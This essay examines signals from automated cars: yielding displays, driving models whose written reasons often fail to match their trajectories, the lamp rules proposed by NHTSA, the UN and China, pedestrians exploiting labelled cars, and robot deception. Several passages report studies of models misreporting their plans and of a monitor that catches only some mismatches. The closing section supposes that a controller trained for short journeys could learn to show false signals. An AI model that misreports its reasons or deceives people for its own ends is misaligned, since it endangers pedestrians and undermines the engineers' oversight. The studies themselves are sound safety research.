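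A signal can also be true when it appears and false two seconds later, because the machine's plan has changed. Suppose a car shows "yielding" to a woman at the kerb, who then glances at her phone. The controller lowers its estimate of how likely she is to cross, and the car releases its brakes. She looks up, remembers the sign and steps out. Every component has worked as its designers intended, but even if the sign went off promptly, she missed the change because she was looking at her phone.

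A signal can be true and still mislead someone who reads too much into it. For example, a van in the near lane shows "yielding" and stops, and a cyclist concludes that the road is clear, although a car is coming in the next lane. A pedestrian can make the same kind of mistake by acting on a signal meant for somebody else. Kaleefathullah and colleagues point out that, to the pedestrian, this looks the same as their failure trials, in which the light comes on but the car doesn't stop for her.

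Finally, a machine can misreport its plan. Suppose a robotaxi's software generates the message "slowing for the pedestrian on the right", and a screen displays it, but the robotaxi is slowing because the car ahead has braked. The pedestrian reads the message and is already stepping out when the car ahead moves off and the robotaxi follows it.

This last case is harder to find than an ordinary fault, though the two can look alike. An engineer can detect a stuck sign by comparing it with the controller's recorded plan. If a single neural network produces both the sentence and the movement, the engineer may have no separate record of the reason for the movement to compare with the sentence.

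### Cars that give reasons

Several research groups now build driving systems of this kind, known as vision-language-action models. The model takes in camera images and produces a trajectory, which is the path the car should follow over the next few seconds, along with text about what it is going to do and why. The text could help engineers check a car, and it could reassure passengers. The studies below tested the text only in datasets and simulators, but a designer could easily be tempted to display it on the outside of a car.

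Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026), in *Drive the Thoughts*, collected 150 pairs of statements and trajectories from NVIDIA's open model Alpamayo 1.5. They first checked the statements without looking at the trajectories. Fifty were unreliable, mostly because they described something that wasn't in the scene, such as a car ahead that was really in the next lane. Only three of the eight statements about yielding were reliable, though eight is too few to say much.

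Of the 150 statements, 100 were reliable, but only 74 of those were followed by the manoeuvre they described. Of the 26 trajectories that didn't match the statement, seven were unsafe, compared with two of the 74 that did.

Yu and colleagues chose their scenes to cover many kinds of driving, so 26% isn't the rate on an average trip. It also can't be used as the false-signal rate in the crossing example, because it covers all manoeuvres, not just cars failing to yield.

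*Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) found a much higher rate of disagreement. The study took scenes in which a model's text described an upcoming move to the left or right and checked on which side the trajectory ended. The text and trajectory agreed in 71 of 155 scenes for Alpamayo 1.5 and in 59 of 121 for the older Alpamayo-R1, about the rate expected by chance. For a third model, AutoVLA, they agreed in 187 of 202 scenes from another dataset.

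The figures for the Alpamayo models probably exaggerate the problem. Yu and colleagues describe a car whose text announced a nudge to the left and whose trajectory ended 6.58 m to the right of its original heading. The road curved right, and relative to its lane the car had moved from 0.96 m right of the centre to 0.54 m left of it, as the text described. A check based only on the endpoint would count this as a contradiction.

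Bends probably don't explain everything, though. They should scatter the endpoints in both directions, but the "left" trajectories should still end somewhat to the left of the "right" ones on average. For Alpamayo 1.5, the medians were 0.01 m apart. The careful human labels give the better estimate of how often the text is wrong, and that error rate is high enough to concern anyone thinking of showing the text to pedestrians.

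### Why a stated reason need not be the cause

The text and the trajectory can agree without one producing the other. In the models that Manalu and colleagues tested, the part that plans the trajectory also receives information from the cameras and data on the car's recent motion. It can use these inputs to plan for the car to slow down while relying little on the text, which the model has derived from the same scene.

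Some agreement will also arise by chance. If a car slows in 80% of scenes and its text mentions slowing in 80% of scenes, the two will match 68% of the time even if they are unrelated.

Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, call reasoning functional if it improves the driving and faithful if it reflects how the model chose its action. They compared two versions of the driving model Alpamayo on 200 samples. One version had extra training by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs. This training often improved the trajectory while the reasoning stayed the same or got worse. They also point out that consistency at every step is necessary for faithfulness but doesn't prove it, because the model may still choose its action without using the text.

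Rewarding better explanations can make them match the driving less closely, because the reward encourages plausible sentences whether or not they describe the car's next move. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), NVIDIA's account of the earlier model, reports that training for reasoning quality alone raised the reasoning score but worsened both the trajectories and their agreement with the reasoning.

The most direct test is to change the text and see whether the car's path changes too. Manalu and colleagues kept the images fixed and rewrote the stated decision, for example from "nudge left" to "nudge right". They also tried deleting the text. To allow for sensitivity to mere wording, they subtracted the change that a harmless paraphrase caused. For comparison, they measured how far the path moved when they blanked the cameras. These are the average shifts in metres:

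| Model | Decision rewritten | Text deleted | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 0.20 | 0.45 | 2.37 |
| ORION | −0.02 | 0.18 | 2.41 |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 0.48 | 0.22 | 3.24 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 0.64 | 0.01 | 3.28 |

Reversing the decision in ORION's text changed its path no more than rewording the decision did. AutoVLA shows the risk of reading too much into agreement between a model's text and its turns. Its text matched its turns better than that of any other model that could be scored, but deleting the text changed its path more than reversing the decision did.

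Alpamayo 1.5 is harder to classify. It drove almost exactly the same without any text, but a false statement could still send it off course. Its stated reasons seem to have some influence on its driving without being the main cause.

Other tests have given mixed results. *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) reports that removing a model's reasoning barely changed its planning, while removing navigation information and data on the car's own motion made it much worse. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) found no significant correlation across models between correctly answering questions about causes in a scene and predicting the right trajectory. That is weaker evidence about any single model, because it compares different models.

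Yu and colleagues, however, report that Alpamayo 1.5's reasoning did shape its actions in a test in the CARLA driving simulator, though ORION's did not. *VLADriveBench* (2026), which describes the test, cautions that the size of the effect is an upper limit, because the simulator's images differ from the real ones on which the Alpamayo models trained. This difference probably weakened the models' vision and gave their reasoning text more influence than usual.

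So some of these explanations do affect how the car drives, though even in the best case here the images mattered several times as much as the words. A pedestrian also can't tell whether the car in front of her runs such a model.

### Showing uncertainty

A display could show how sure the controller is that the car will yield. In principle this could rescue a display that is too unreliable to use. Take the crossing example again, with 80% of cars yielding and the harm of a collision at 99. A plain display that lights up on 95% of yielding cars and 10% of the others isn't worth acting on. Now split it into two signals:

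| | Yielding cars that show it | Other cars that show it | Odds that the car will yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yielding, sure" | 85% | 0.5% | 680 to 1 |
| "Yielding, unsure" | 10% | 9.5% | about 4 to 1 |

She needs odds better than 99 to 1, so she can cross when the car signals "sure" and should wait when it signals "unsure". She can now use its signal in most of the encounters where it yields, although the car is no more reliable than before.

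This works only if the controller is unsure when it should be. A stuck sign could keep showing "sure", and if a sensor misses a pedestrian, the controller has no reason to be unsure. The pedestrian would also have to notice the difference in a second or two. The earlier experiment with high- and low-confidence cues doesn't show whether people would use such a signal well, because the car always yielded.

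### Withdrawing the signal

The timings from Leeds suggest that switching the sign off when the plan changes would often come too late. The false light appeared about 2.8 seconds before the car arrived. If the controller had switched it off after one second, a pedestrian who took half a second to react to each change in the light and walked at 1.4 m/s would have stopped 1.4 m into a lane just over four metres wide, in the path of a car 1.3 seconds away.

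A sign that turns off is also ambiguous. The participants in Leeds knew that a car with its sign off might still yield, and on a real street the sign could have turned off because the car had calculated that the pedestrian had finished crossing.

It would be safer for the controller to keep yielding once the sign is lit, unless that becomes dangerous. The woman with the phone would then have found the car still waiting. The car would sometimes stop needlessly for people who never cross, and the operator would have to accept this in advance. For models that write out their decisions, *Commit2Drive* (2026) notes that existing methods mostly use training to encourage actions that match those decisions, and that guarantees come mainly from rule-based safeguards outside the model.

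### Tying the sign to the brakes

A more mechanical remedy is an interlock that lets the sign light up only while the car is braking or standing still. As long as the interlock worked, the sign could not stay stuck on while the car drove past at full speed.

In the Leeds experiment, the group whose light normally came on after braking began was no safer at either failure. But in those failures the light came on without any braking, which an interlock would prevent. The result shows that people accustomed to a late light don't reliably check the car's motion. The experiment didn't measure how often an interlocked light would be wrong.

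Since cars also brake for other reasons, a car should show the sign only if it also plans to yield. Suppose one non-yielding car in 100 wrongly produces a plan to yield, and one in ten brakes early. If the two are independent, one non-yielding car in 1,000 will show the sign falsely. That is a tenth of the rate from relying on the plan alone, but still above the limit of about one in 2,600 for a serious injury. Independence is an optimistic assumption, because a car that wrongly plans to yield will usually brake too.

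The interlock delays the signal, and in Leeds people entered the road later when the light came on after braking had begun. Pedestrians would lose little time if the car were already crawling or stopped, so the interlock makes most sense in those situations, where displays are also most useful.

### Checking what the model wrote

Developers can also reward agreement between text and trajectory during training. *WorkDrive* (2026) describes one such reward, which compares the manoeuvre a model declares with the curvature of its path. Yu and colleagues found their 26 mismatches in Alpamayo 1.5 after it had gone through training meant to improve this agreement. Foutter and colleagues trained a separate model to score the reasoning at every step and used its scores as a reward. This improved their measure of faithfulness by a modest 4% over the existing method of rewarding agreement.

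Another option is to catch mismatches as they happen. Yu and colleagues gave a language model the text, the trajectory and the car's position relative to its lane, and asked it whether the text matched the trajectory. The best version, using Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, caught 21 of the 26 mismatches and raised four false alarms on the other 74 pairs. Without the lane information, it caught 18 and raised 15 false alarms. The version with lane information is therefore useful for deciding when to keep a sentence off a screen.

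It is less useful as a safety alarm. The same version flagged seven of the nine unsafe trajectories, but also 18 of the 91 safe ones. The two unsafe trajectories it missed matched their text, and comparing a car's words with its path cannot detect a car that announces a dangerous manoeuvre and then carries it out.

A simpler fix for the pedestrian would be to base the sign on whether the planned trajectory stops short of where she is standing, and to ignore the model's sentences. The sign would then give her no reason for the stop, but she doesn't need one to cross safely.

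None of these remedies helps a cyclist who takes a van's honest "yielding" signal to mean that both lanes are clear. Kaleefathullah and colleagues recommend teaching people that a sign may be meant for somebody else, and Holländer and colleagues want training and a common design across manufacturers. Neither experiment tested whether teaching works. Participants in both had the display clearly explained beforehand, but a third of those in Leeds still relied on it and stepped into the road.

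## Telling people that a machine is driving

A marker lamp shows that a machine is driving the car, but not what the car will do next. The signal stays accurate even if the car's plan changes from stopping to driving through. But a pedestrian who sees it has to guess the car's next move from what she believes about automated cars in general.

In the earlier crossing example, a safe crossing has a payoff of 1 and a collision has a payoff of −99. If the pedestrian thinks automated cars yield four times in five, stepping out in front of a car with its lamp lit is worth −19 to her on average. If she thinks they always yield, it is worth +1. Some people may believe this without good evidence. Soha's *Mỹ, Trung Quốc xem xét chuẩn hóa đèn tín hiệu*, a Vietnamese news report on American and Chinese plans for the lamps, relays an industry warning that people may assume a car with a lit lamp has detected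 them and will give way.

### Who needs to know

The idea of a light to show that a machine is driving goes back at least to 2011, when Nevada was writing rules for automated driving. Bruce Breslow, the head of the state's motor vehicle department, called the proposed light the "Bresbulb", as the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith recalls in *Turquoise lamps on cars that cannot drive themselves*.

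People most clearly need to be told that a machine is driving when someone is sitting in the driver's seat. Engineers classify driving automation by level. At Level 2, the car can steer and brake, but the driver must constantly watch the road. At Level 3, the system drives in certain conditions and the driver may look away, but must take over when prompted. Levels 4 and 5 don't rely on a driver to take over. A police officer who sees a man watching a film at the wheel can't tell whether the car is a Level 3 car working as intended or a Level 2 car with a reckless driver. Mercedes-Benz fitted turquoise lights to cars with Drive Pilot, its Level 3 system, for this reason, according to Jalopnik's *NHTSA Proposes Cyan Lights For AVs, And Other Conveniently Tesla-Specific Changes*. An accurate light is enough for the officer, who only needs to know which type of car it is.

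A signal that a machine is driving helps a police officer less when the car is an empty robotaxi, since he can see through the window that nobody is driving. It could still be useful from further away, for example if he is directing traffic at night and needs to know that the next car may not respond to his hand signals. But San Francisco police would not have learned from it why the automated car they pulled over in 2022 moved forward again.

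GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS marker lamps* (2026) summarises a proposal to a UN working group that gives traffic enforcement, the smooth passage of emergency vehicles and social acceptance as reasons for the lamps. NHTSA also mentions their value to first responders, according to Legal 500's *NHTSA Closes Out 2026 With Major AV, Tire And Recall Initiatives* (2026). This benefit is plausible, but the argument for it doesn't include a measurement of how much time a lamp saves an ambulance crew.

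Other drivers could adjust their expectations if they knew a machine was driving. Someone who knows how awkwardly self-driving cars behave at four-way junctions can wait until the car has gone. The experiment by Harkin and colleagues suggests that many people wouldn't recognise a self-driving car without a lamp to mark it.

People may also feel entitled to know what they are dealing with, whether or not it changes what they do. Some of Nordhoff and colleagues' interviewees tried to make eye contact with an empty car, which a lamp might have prevented. Smith notes that a UN road-safety forum recommends that Level 4 and 5 systems inform other road users of their status and intentions. Legal 500 reports that NHTSA cites an international survey in which more than 80% of drivers wanted to be able to identify automated vehicles by a lamp. The survey does not show what drivers would do with that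 information. They might keep their distance from an automated car or cut in front of it.

### The crossing game

In *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities*, Adam Millard-Ball (2018) used game theory to argue that automated cars will be so risk-averse that pedestrians can step out in front of them with impunity. His argument is about the cars' behaviour, and a label matters because pedestrians can use it to recognise the cars that behave this way.

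Suppose 20% of the cars on a street are automated and always yield to anyone who steps out, while human drivers keep going half the time. With the same payoffs as before, stepping out is worthwhile only if the chance that the car keeps going is below 1%.

| What the pedestrian sees | Chance that the car goes | Average value of stepping out |
|---|---|---|
| Any car, when no cars have labels | 40% | −39 |
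| A labelled car | 0% | +1 |
| An unlabelled car, when all automated cars have labels | 50% | −49 |

Without labels, the pedestrian waits for every car, and the automated ones drive past her as if they had human drivers. Stepping out would benefit her only if more than 98% of the traffic were automated. With labels, she steps out in front of the automated cars and waits for the rest, so she can exploit even the first automated car on the street.

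An operator loses time through many small delays. A labelled car that meets 30 such pedestrians an hour and loses eight seconds to each is delayed by four minutes every hour. Millard-Ball expected this disadvantage to hamper the adoption of automated cars, but he also thought the cars could help cities shift towards neighbourhoods designed for pedestrians. Some of the time the passengers lose is saved by the 30 pedestrians, who no longer have to wait.

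Jason Thompson and Gemma Read make a similar argument in an essay that Billington (2019) republished as *How humans and animals might ruin the autonomous vehicle utopia*. They consider programming autonomous cars to hit people occasionally, which would keep pedestrians cautious but is hard to defend legally or morally. They also consider barriers between cars and pedestrians, which would be enormously expensive and make streets less pleasant. Leaving the cars unlabelled would be far cheaper than either, at least while most drivers are human, but it would protect the cars by keeping pedestrians from knowing which ones drive themselves.

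Drivers can also exploit a car they know is automated. Land Line's *DOT clearing path for driverless vehicles* quotes Maxim Vovenko's public comment on NHTSA's lamp proposal. He predicts, without data, that drivers who expect an automated car to be cautious may cut in front of it, force it to yield for no reason, or brake-check it (brake sharply just ahead of it).

### Why she might wait anyway

The game leaves out the law, including fines for crossing illegally. Suppose crossing immediately saves a pedestrian five seconds, which is worth about 3 cents if she values an hour at $20. If police fine one illegal crosser in 1,000, and the fine is $50, crossing costs her an average of 5 cents, more than the time saved is worth. Even light enforcement could therefore discourage her from stepping out in the middle of a block.

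At a marked crossing, though, the law often gives the pedestrian priority. In California, the human drivers in the example, who fail to stop half the time, would be breaking the law when they do so. A label would then help her claim a priority she already has, and it would be odd to call that exploitation. The word fits better when she steps out where she has no right of way, or when a driver cuts in.

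Habit would also hold many people back. Someone who has waited for cars all her life will probably keep waiting, and in mixed traffic she would be right to. If she mistakes 2% of unlabelled cars for labelled ones, perhaps because of a reflection or a similar light, human drivers account for about 7% of the cars she takes to be automated. About 4% of the cars she takes to be automated will then keep going, well above the 1% she can accept. Stepping out would be worthwhile only if she mistook fewer than about one unlabelled car in 200.

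Automated cars also don't always yield. If a collision has a payoff of −9,999, the pedestrian should step out only if fewer than one labelled car in 10,000 would fail to stop. The Waymos that drove past Geoffrey Fowler in San Francisco might well have braked if he had kept walking, but his test shows that a pedestrian can't treat the label as a guarantee that the car will stop.

But a pedestrian can often take advantage of a self-driving car without relying on its emergency braking. If she steps out early enough, the car can stop comfortably. An attentive human driver could too, but might choose not to, so the label makes her more confident that the car will slow down. The risk that the car fails to yield therefore deters people who would step out at the last moment more than those who would step out early.

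If every company uses the same lamp, the lamp also doesn't show which company's car is approaching. Suppose nine in ten labelled cars always yield, and the tenth belongs to a company whose cars fail to yield half the time. A labelled car then fails to yield 5% of the time, and stepping out is worth −4 on average, so a pedestrian should wait for all of them. The careless company's cars would protect the careful company's cars from exploitation, as long as pedestrians couldn't tell them apart by shape or paintwork. Pedestrians can usually tell a robotaxi with roof sensors from an ordinary saloon, so this protection may be small.

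Pedestrians have much more at stake than operators in the belief that a lit car always yields, because a pedestrian may be killed if the belief is false, while the car loses a few seconds if it is true.

### Disclosed machines in laboratory games

Social norms could also restrain people, because many would feel bad about making a stranger brake for their convenience. Laboratory experiments can test whether they would feel bad about doing the same to a computer.

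In *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation*, Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019) had people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a human or a bot. In each round, both players choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. The researchers told some participants truthfully whether their partner was a human or a bot, and misled the others into believing the opposite.

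The bots were better than humans at getting people to cooperate, but only while participants didn't know they were bots. Participants also stayed biased against partners they believed were bots, even after those partners had cooperated for many rounds. People who know they are dealing with a machine may therefore treat it worse than its behaviour deserves, and experience may not correct this quickly.

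A low opinion of machines could explain that result, and so could a greater willingness to take advantage of them. *Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021) distinguished between these explanations. In nine experiments, people played economic games with a human or an artificial agent. The game most like two road users who both want to go first was chicken, in which each player wants the other to give way and both do badly if neither does. Participants expected the artificial agents to be as cooperative as humans, but they were less willing to cooperate in return and exploited the machines more than they exploited people.

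This is worse for operators than Millard-Ball's argument alone. In his game, a pedestrian steps out because it is safe. Karpus and colleagues' participants took advantage of machines even though they expected machines and humans to behave alike. Suppose a pedestrian knows that the car will stop whoever is driving. Crossing is worth 1 to her, but the embarrassment of making a person brake subtracts 2. She would wait for a human driver, since crossing would be worth 1 − 2 = −1, but step out in front of a machine. Labelling driverless cars could therefore change her behaviour even where every human driver yields.

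People may not be more willing to exploit machines than humans in every country. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025) compared participants in the United States and Japan. Americans exploited artificial agents more than humans, while participants in Japan treated the two about equally. The researchers link this difference to emotion, because only the Americans expected to feel much less guilty about exploiting a machine than a human. A trial of marker lamps in Tokyo might therefore be a poor guide to how drivers in Phoenix would react to them.

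These games also differ from traffic in two important ways. Players risk a small sum of money, whereas somebody who misjudges a car risks her life. And cutting in front of a robotaxi often delays a passenger. A pedestrian who notices the passenger might feel some of the guilt she would feel towards a driver, but she would feel none towards a delivery robot or an empty robotaxi.

### Labels tested on the road

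Experiments with labelled vehicles have so far found less evidence of exploitation than the laboratory games did. For *Interaction between pedestrians and automated vehicles* (2018), Rodríguez Palmeiro, van der Kint and colleagues had 24 people stand beside a closed road in the Netherlands as a car approached and sometimes stopped. In some trials it looked like an ordinary car with an attentive driver. In others it carried "self-driving" signs on the roof, or on the bonnet and door, while the person in the driver's seat paid no attention and a passenger secretly steered with a joystick.

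The researchers measured each person's critical gap, the smallest gap in front of the car in which they would still start to cross. Neither this gap nor reported stress differed significantly between the ordinary car and the apparently automated ones. Most participants noticed the differences in appearance and said these influenced them. About half thought the car had driven itself at least some of the time.

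With only 24 people, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. A simple paired comparison of that size has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is at least about 0.6 standard deviations. Participants also had no reason to think a car with a sign on its roof would always stop for them, because they had just watched some that didn't. In the crossing game, a label changes behaviour only if people associate it with yielding, so this result is as consistent with the game as with the view that labels have no effect.

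Fuest, Feierle and colleagues tested 40 people in a driving simulator for *Effects of marking automated vehicles on human drivers on highways* (2020). Each person met an automated car at roadworks, in a traffic jam and during a lane change, once with a marking on the car and once without. The car kept strictly to German traffic rules, so it drove somewhat differently from most people. The marking had no effect on how drivers behaved or on how appropriate or disturbing they found the car. The researchers suggest that people may have recognised the car by how it drove. They also note that participants were meeting it for the first time and might adapt after repeated encounters.

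*Behavioral adaptations of human drivers interacting with automated vehicles* (Soni, Reddy and colleagues, 2022), a field experiment with 18 drivers, found the opposite. It compared how people drove around an ordinary car and around one they believed was automated. Drivers accepted significantly smaller gaps in front of the apparently automated car and left less room when they pulled in after overtaking it. They came even closer after receiving favourable information about automated cars. Vovenko predicts this behaviour in his comment to NHTSA, though the experiment's sample was very small.

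The studies may disagree less than they seem to. A driver who cuts in too closely will usually end up with a dented car, but a pedestrian who makes the same mistake may be killed. If a collision counts as −99 for the driver and −9,999 for the pedestrian, the driver can accept a 1% risk that the pedestrian can't. It would therefore make sense for drivers to start exploiting automated cars before pedestrians do. Nordhoff and colleagues' interviewees described exploitation by both groups, but in the virtual-reality experiment in Leeds, pedestrians who believed the cars were automated were if anything more cautious.

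None of these experiments gave people months to learn that labelled cars give way, which they would need to learn before they could exploit it. To test this fairly, researchers could fit lamps to a random half of a fleet and count how often drivers cut in. If drivers cut in during 5% of encounters with cars without lamps, about 8,200 encounters in each half would give an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 6%. The cars would have to look ordinary, so privately owned Level 3 cars would suit the test better than robotaxis, most of which people already recognise by their sensors.

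### Rules for the lamps

The car industry has had guidance on marker lamps since 2019. SAE International's *Automated Driving System (ADS) Marker Lamp* (J3134), revised in December 2025, covers how the lamps should perform and when they should switch on. It is a recommended practice, so manufacturers can ignore it unless a government writes it into law.

In the United States, NHTSA announced in 2025 that it would revise its lighting standard, FMVSS No. 108, for automated vehicles without manual controls. On 23 October 2026 it issued a proposal (docket NHTSA-2026-1519) that also specifies how a marker lamp must look if a manufacturer chooses to fit one. Legal 500 describes the specification as broadly in line with J3134, with certain exceptions.

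A UN Regulation is at an earlier stage. *ADS marker lamps* (2026), a working draft dated 7 September from GTB, an international group of vehicle-lighting experts, would cover cars, buses, lorries, trailers and some light four-wheeled vehicles. On 20 October, China's industry ministry opened a consultation on a new version of its mandatory lighting standard, which includes marker lamps, according to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026). The guide's compiler used language models to prepare it and warns that it is not authoritative.

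| | Colour | When the lamp is lit | Status of the lamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE J3134 | Turquoise | While an automated driving system is engaged | Voluntary guidance |
| NHTSA proposal | Cyan | While the system is driving and nobody has to monitor the road | Optional, with rules if fitted |
| Draft UN Regulation | Blue-green | Automatically, while the system is driving | Rules if fitted; countries may be able to ban it |
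| Chinese draft | Blue-green | Tied to activation of a system at Level 3 or above | Part of a draft mandatory standard |

The colours are close enough that most people would give them the same name. NHTSA prefers cyan because red, amber, white and flashing blue already have meanings on the road, according to UA.News' *NHTSA proposes cyan lights for autonomous vehicles*, which cites an article in The Verge. This creates a problem, because designers of displays of intent like cyan for the same reason. Somebody who had learned to read the cyan band in Colley, Kopp and colleagues' experiment could easily mistake a cyan marker lamp for a signal that the car will stop.

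NHTSA's draft would partly prevent this. According to Potter, in *Feds Wants Robotaxis To Use Cyan Lights To Signal Self-Driving Mode*, the lamps must burn steadily and all switch on and off together. A vehicle would carry between four and eight, at least 15 inches (38 cm) above the ground and visibly separate from its other lights. Manufacturers could not add more cyan lights along the body, which would apparently rule out a cyan yielding band on a car with marker lamps. The UN proposal that GlobalAutoRegs summarises also forbids flashing. It lets the marker lamp share a position with the direction indicator if the lamp goes dark on the side where the indicator is working.

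The activation rules seem similar but may differ when a Level 3 system issues a takeover request. NHTSA requires the lamp to go out as soon as anyone is expected to monitor the road again. The UN draft ties the lamp to whether the system is driving, and the system may keep driving for several seconds after the request. During those seconds, the lamp could be lit even though the driver should be returning her attention to the road.

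Brightness affects who can use the information. Jalopnik reports that NHTSA's lamps may be no brighter than parking lights, and Soha's report notes that strong sunlight could make such lamps hard to see. The UN draft has separate daytime and night-time levels. A fairly dim lamp would still help an officer walking up to a stopped car. It would be less useful to a pedestrian or driver looking for a car to exploit from 50 m away, or to a police driver trying to work out at a distance why a car isn't pulling over.

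Because NHTSA would let manufacturers decide whether to fit the lamps, an unlit car could still be automated. If 20% of cars are automated and half of those have lamps, one in nine unlit cars is automated. An officer directing traffic would still have to allow for the possibility that an unlit car has no driver.

Companies will probably fit the lamps where they benefit from them. The maker of a privately owned Level 3 car has a good reason to fit them, because police might otherwise stop its customers for not watching the road. A robotaxi company has less to gain and some reason to fear that other drivers would exploit its cars, so it may leave the lamps off. A voluntary rule would therefore put lamps on the cars whose type is hardest to judge from outside, which is a decent outcome. A mandatory lamp would give police more certainty, but there is too little evidence on how drivers react to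 rule out an increase in dangerous cutting in.

By 2 November NHTSA had received about 30 comments, according to Land Line. Several complained about the glare of LED headlights, which the same proposal covers. Land Line gives the comment deadline as 26 November, while Legal 500 gives 11:59 p.m. on 25 November. NHTSA would still have to consider the comments and issue a final rule before any of these specifications took effect.

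### Lit lamps and responsible drivers

Mercedes-Benz has the most experience with turquoise lamps in America. Potter says that it tested them on Drive Pilot cars in California and Nevada between 2023 and 2025. SlashGear's *The NHTSA Wants Custom Lights To Identify Driverless Cars* reports that the company, in NHTSA's notice, supports the lamps as a quick way to inform drivers and police, provided that the public has learned what they mean. Neither account gives figures on whether other drivers noticed the lamps or drove differently. UA.News says that Mercedes-Benz later gave up the idea in favour of a "Level 2++" system. This is still a Level 2 system, which requires the driver to keep watching the road, so under NHTSA's draft a car using it would have to keep its cyan lamps off.

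In China, the problem has been lamps on cars whose drivers are still responsible for the driving. In a shopping mall there, Smith found cars from more than one manufacturer with turquoise lights on their bumpers, beside their headlights or on their mirrors. All had only Level 2 driver support. He had seen hardly any such cars on public roads, so his photographs are evidence of how companies were marketing the cars, but not of how many people had encountered one in traffic.

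Even a modest number of Level 2 cars showing the lamp would make it unreliable. Suppose that of every 1,000 cars that pass a police officer, ten have a Level 3 system engaged and show a turquoise lamp. If 50 Level 2 cars show one as well, only one in six cars with a lit lamp has a driver who is allowed to look away. The officer would have to stop all 60 or none. A pedestrian who had learned to expect caution from lit cars could trust them too much, because five in six would have a human driving, perhaps one who was relying too much on the car.

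A company selling Level 2 cars may want them to look more automated than they are because this impresses buyers, even though the harm falls on people outside the car. This is the opposite of the incentive in the crossing game, where a robotaxi operator may want its cars to pass for human-driven ones so that nobody takes advantage of them. A turquoise lamp costs about the same on a Level 2 car as on an automated one, so it can't reliably distinguish them unless false claims are penalized. Smith points to existing rules that might provide such a penalty. China's industry ministry has repeatedly told developers not to exaggerate what driver-support systems can do, and the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 prohibits marketing that is likely to confuse people about a vehicle's automation.

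Chinese regulators have gone back and forth on whether to allow the lamp. According to Driving Vision News, they removed a turquoise automated-driving signal from the final lighting standards published in 2024 while they sought a consensus. *Mainland China's MIIT bars automakers from offering blue ADAS indicator lamps*, an AutoTechInsight article citing CarNewsChina, later reported that the ministry was likely to bar blue driver-assistance lamps from new passenger cars, though its headline presents the ban as settled. The 2019 installation standard allows only white, red, yellow and amber exterior lights, so the blue lamps already had no clear legal basis.

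The draft of October 2026 would replace that standard and reserve a place for blue-green lamps on vehicles with Level 3 systems or above. The consultation runs until 19 December, and Soha reports that the rules would take effect in 2028 if the government adopts them. Until then, a driver in China can't be sure from a turquoise light whether anyone in the other car is supposed to be watching the road. Rules for new cars won't stop owners from fitting turquoise lamps themselves, so Smith wants regulators to watch for retrofits as well as new and imported vehicles.

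## Deliberate deception, selfish and benevolent

A robotaxi's "yielding" sign can come on when the car isn't yielding, either because a component has stuck or because the company programmed it to. A pedestrian who steps out is in the same danger either way, but the remedies differ. A company that finds a stuck sign has good reason to repair it, but one that gains from the false sign has a reason to leave it alone for as long as people believe it.

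### Deception, error, silence and half-truth

To deceive someone is to purposely cause them to believe something false. This is hard to apply to machines, because people disagree about whether a machine has purposes. Danaher (2020), in *Robot Betrayal*, avoids this problem by saying that a robot deceives when it gives a signal, the signal violates the expectations people normally attach to it, and this serves some further end. The end may belong to the robot or to a third party, such as its manufacturer.

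When a display follows a written rule, the purpose it serves is the company's, but a trained controller is a harder case. If training rewards short journeys and the controller also runs the display, it could learn to show "I will not yield" to people it would stop for, even though no engineer chose that rule. By Danaher's definition this would still be deception, because the false signal serves to save time.

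Sharkey and Sharkey (2020) argue in *We need to talk about deception in social robotics!* that deception doesn't require intention, and that what matters is the false belief and the harm it does. That makes sense from the victim's side, but it puts a sign that is stuck in the same category as one programmed to mislead. An auditor would want to tell them apart, and often could, because errors should occur about as often whether or not anyone gains from them. If a fleet's false "I will not yield" displays are ten times as common when its cars are running late, a fault is an unlikely explanation.

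Showing no signal is usually innocent, as when a car has no display, but an operator can mislead people by withholding a signal they have learned to expect. In the earlier crossing example, an unlit display lowered the chance that the car would yield from 80% to about 17%. An operator that wanted pedestrians to wait could therefore deceive them without showing a false message, by leaving the display off on cars that were going to stop.

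A half-truth shows only correct facts but misleads by leaving others out. In *Deception through Half-Truths*, Estornell, Das and Vorobeychik (2020) modelled an observer who predicts an outcome from a set of facts, some of which an adversary has hidden. They proved that hiding facts can distort her beliefs as badly as lying could, provided she doesn't suspect that anyone chose what to hide. They also showed that finding the best facts to hide is, in general, computationally very hard.

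Suppose a robotaxi's screen shows pedestrians which lanes are clear, and a car is coming in the far lane at one crossing in 50. The screen leaves out the far lane whenever a car is coming in it. A pedestrian who ignores the omission will put the chance that the lane is clear at 98%, and she will be wrong every time. If she knows the rule, she can infer from the omission that a car is coming.

### What a robot can be deceptive about

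Danaher sorts robotic deception by what it is about. External state deception concerns the world outside the robot, as when a display shows a clear road when a lorry is approaching. Superficial state deception suggests that the robot has a capacity or internal state that it lacks, as animated eyes would if they turned towards a pedestrian whom the car's sensors had missed. Hidden state deception conceals a capacity or state that the robot does have. In an example Danaher takes from Kaminsky and colleagues, a robot turns its eyes away from someone but keeps filming through a concealed camera.

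A false "yielding" sign fits two of these categories because it suggests a plan to stop that doesn't exist and conceals a plan to drive on. Danaher judges the two very differently. He argues that the first, superficial state deception, usually isn't deception, because behaviour is the best evidence anyone has of what another being feels or intends. On his view, if a robot consistently behaves as though it cares about someone, that person is entitled to believe it does. The signal is deceptive only if the robot's other behaviour contradicts it. A car that shows "yielding" and drives on contradicts the signal within seconds, so the sign is deceptive even by this lenient test.

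Danaher worries most about hidden state deception, because it can amount to betrayal when the robot is a companion or carer. But he thinks people have only "thin" relations with autonomous vehicles, like those between a buyer and a seller, where duties of loyalty are minimal and come largely from contracts and user agreements. This may be fair to passengers, but a pedestrian has no agreement with the company whose car is approaching, so any protection she has against deception must come from the law.

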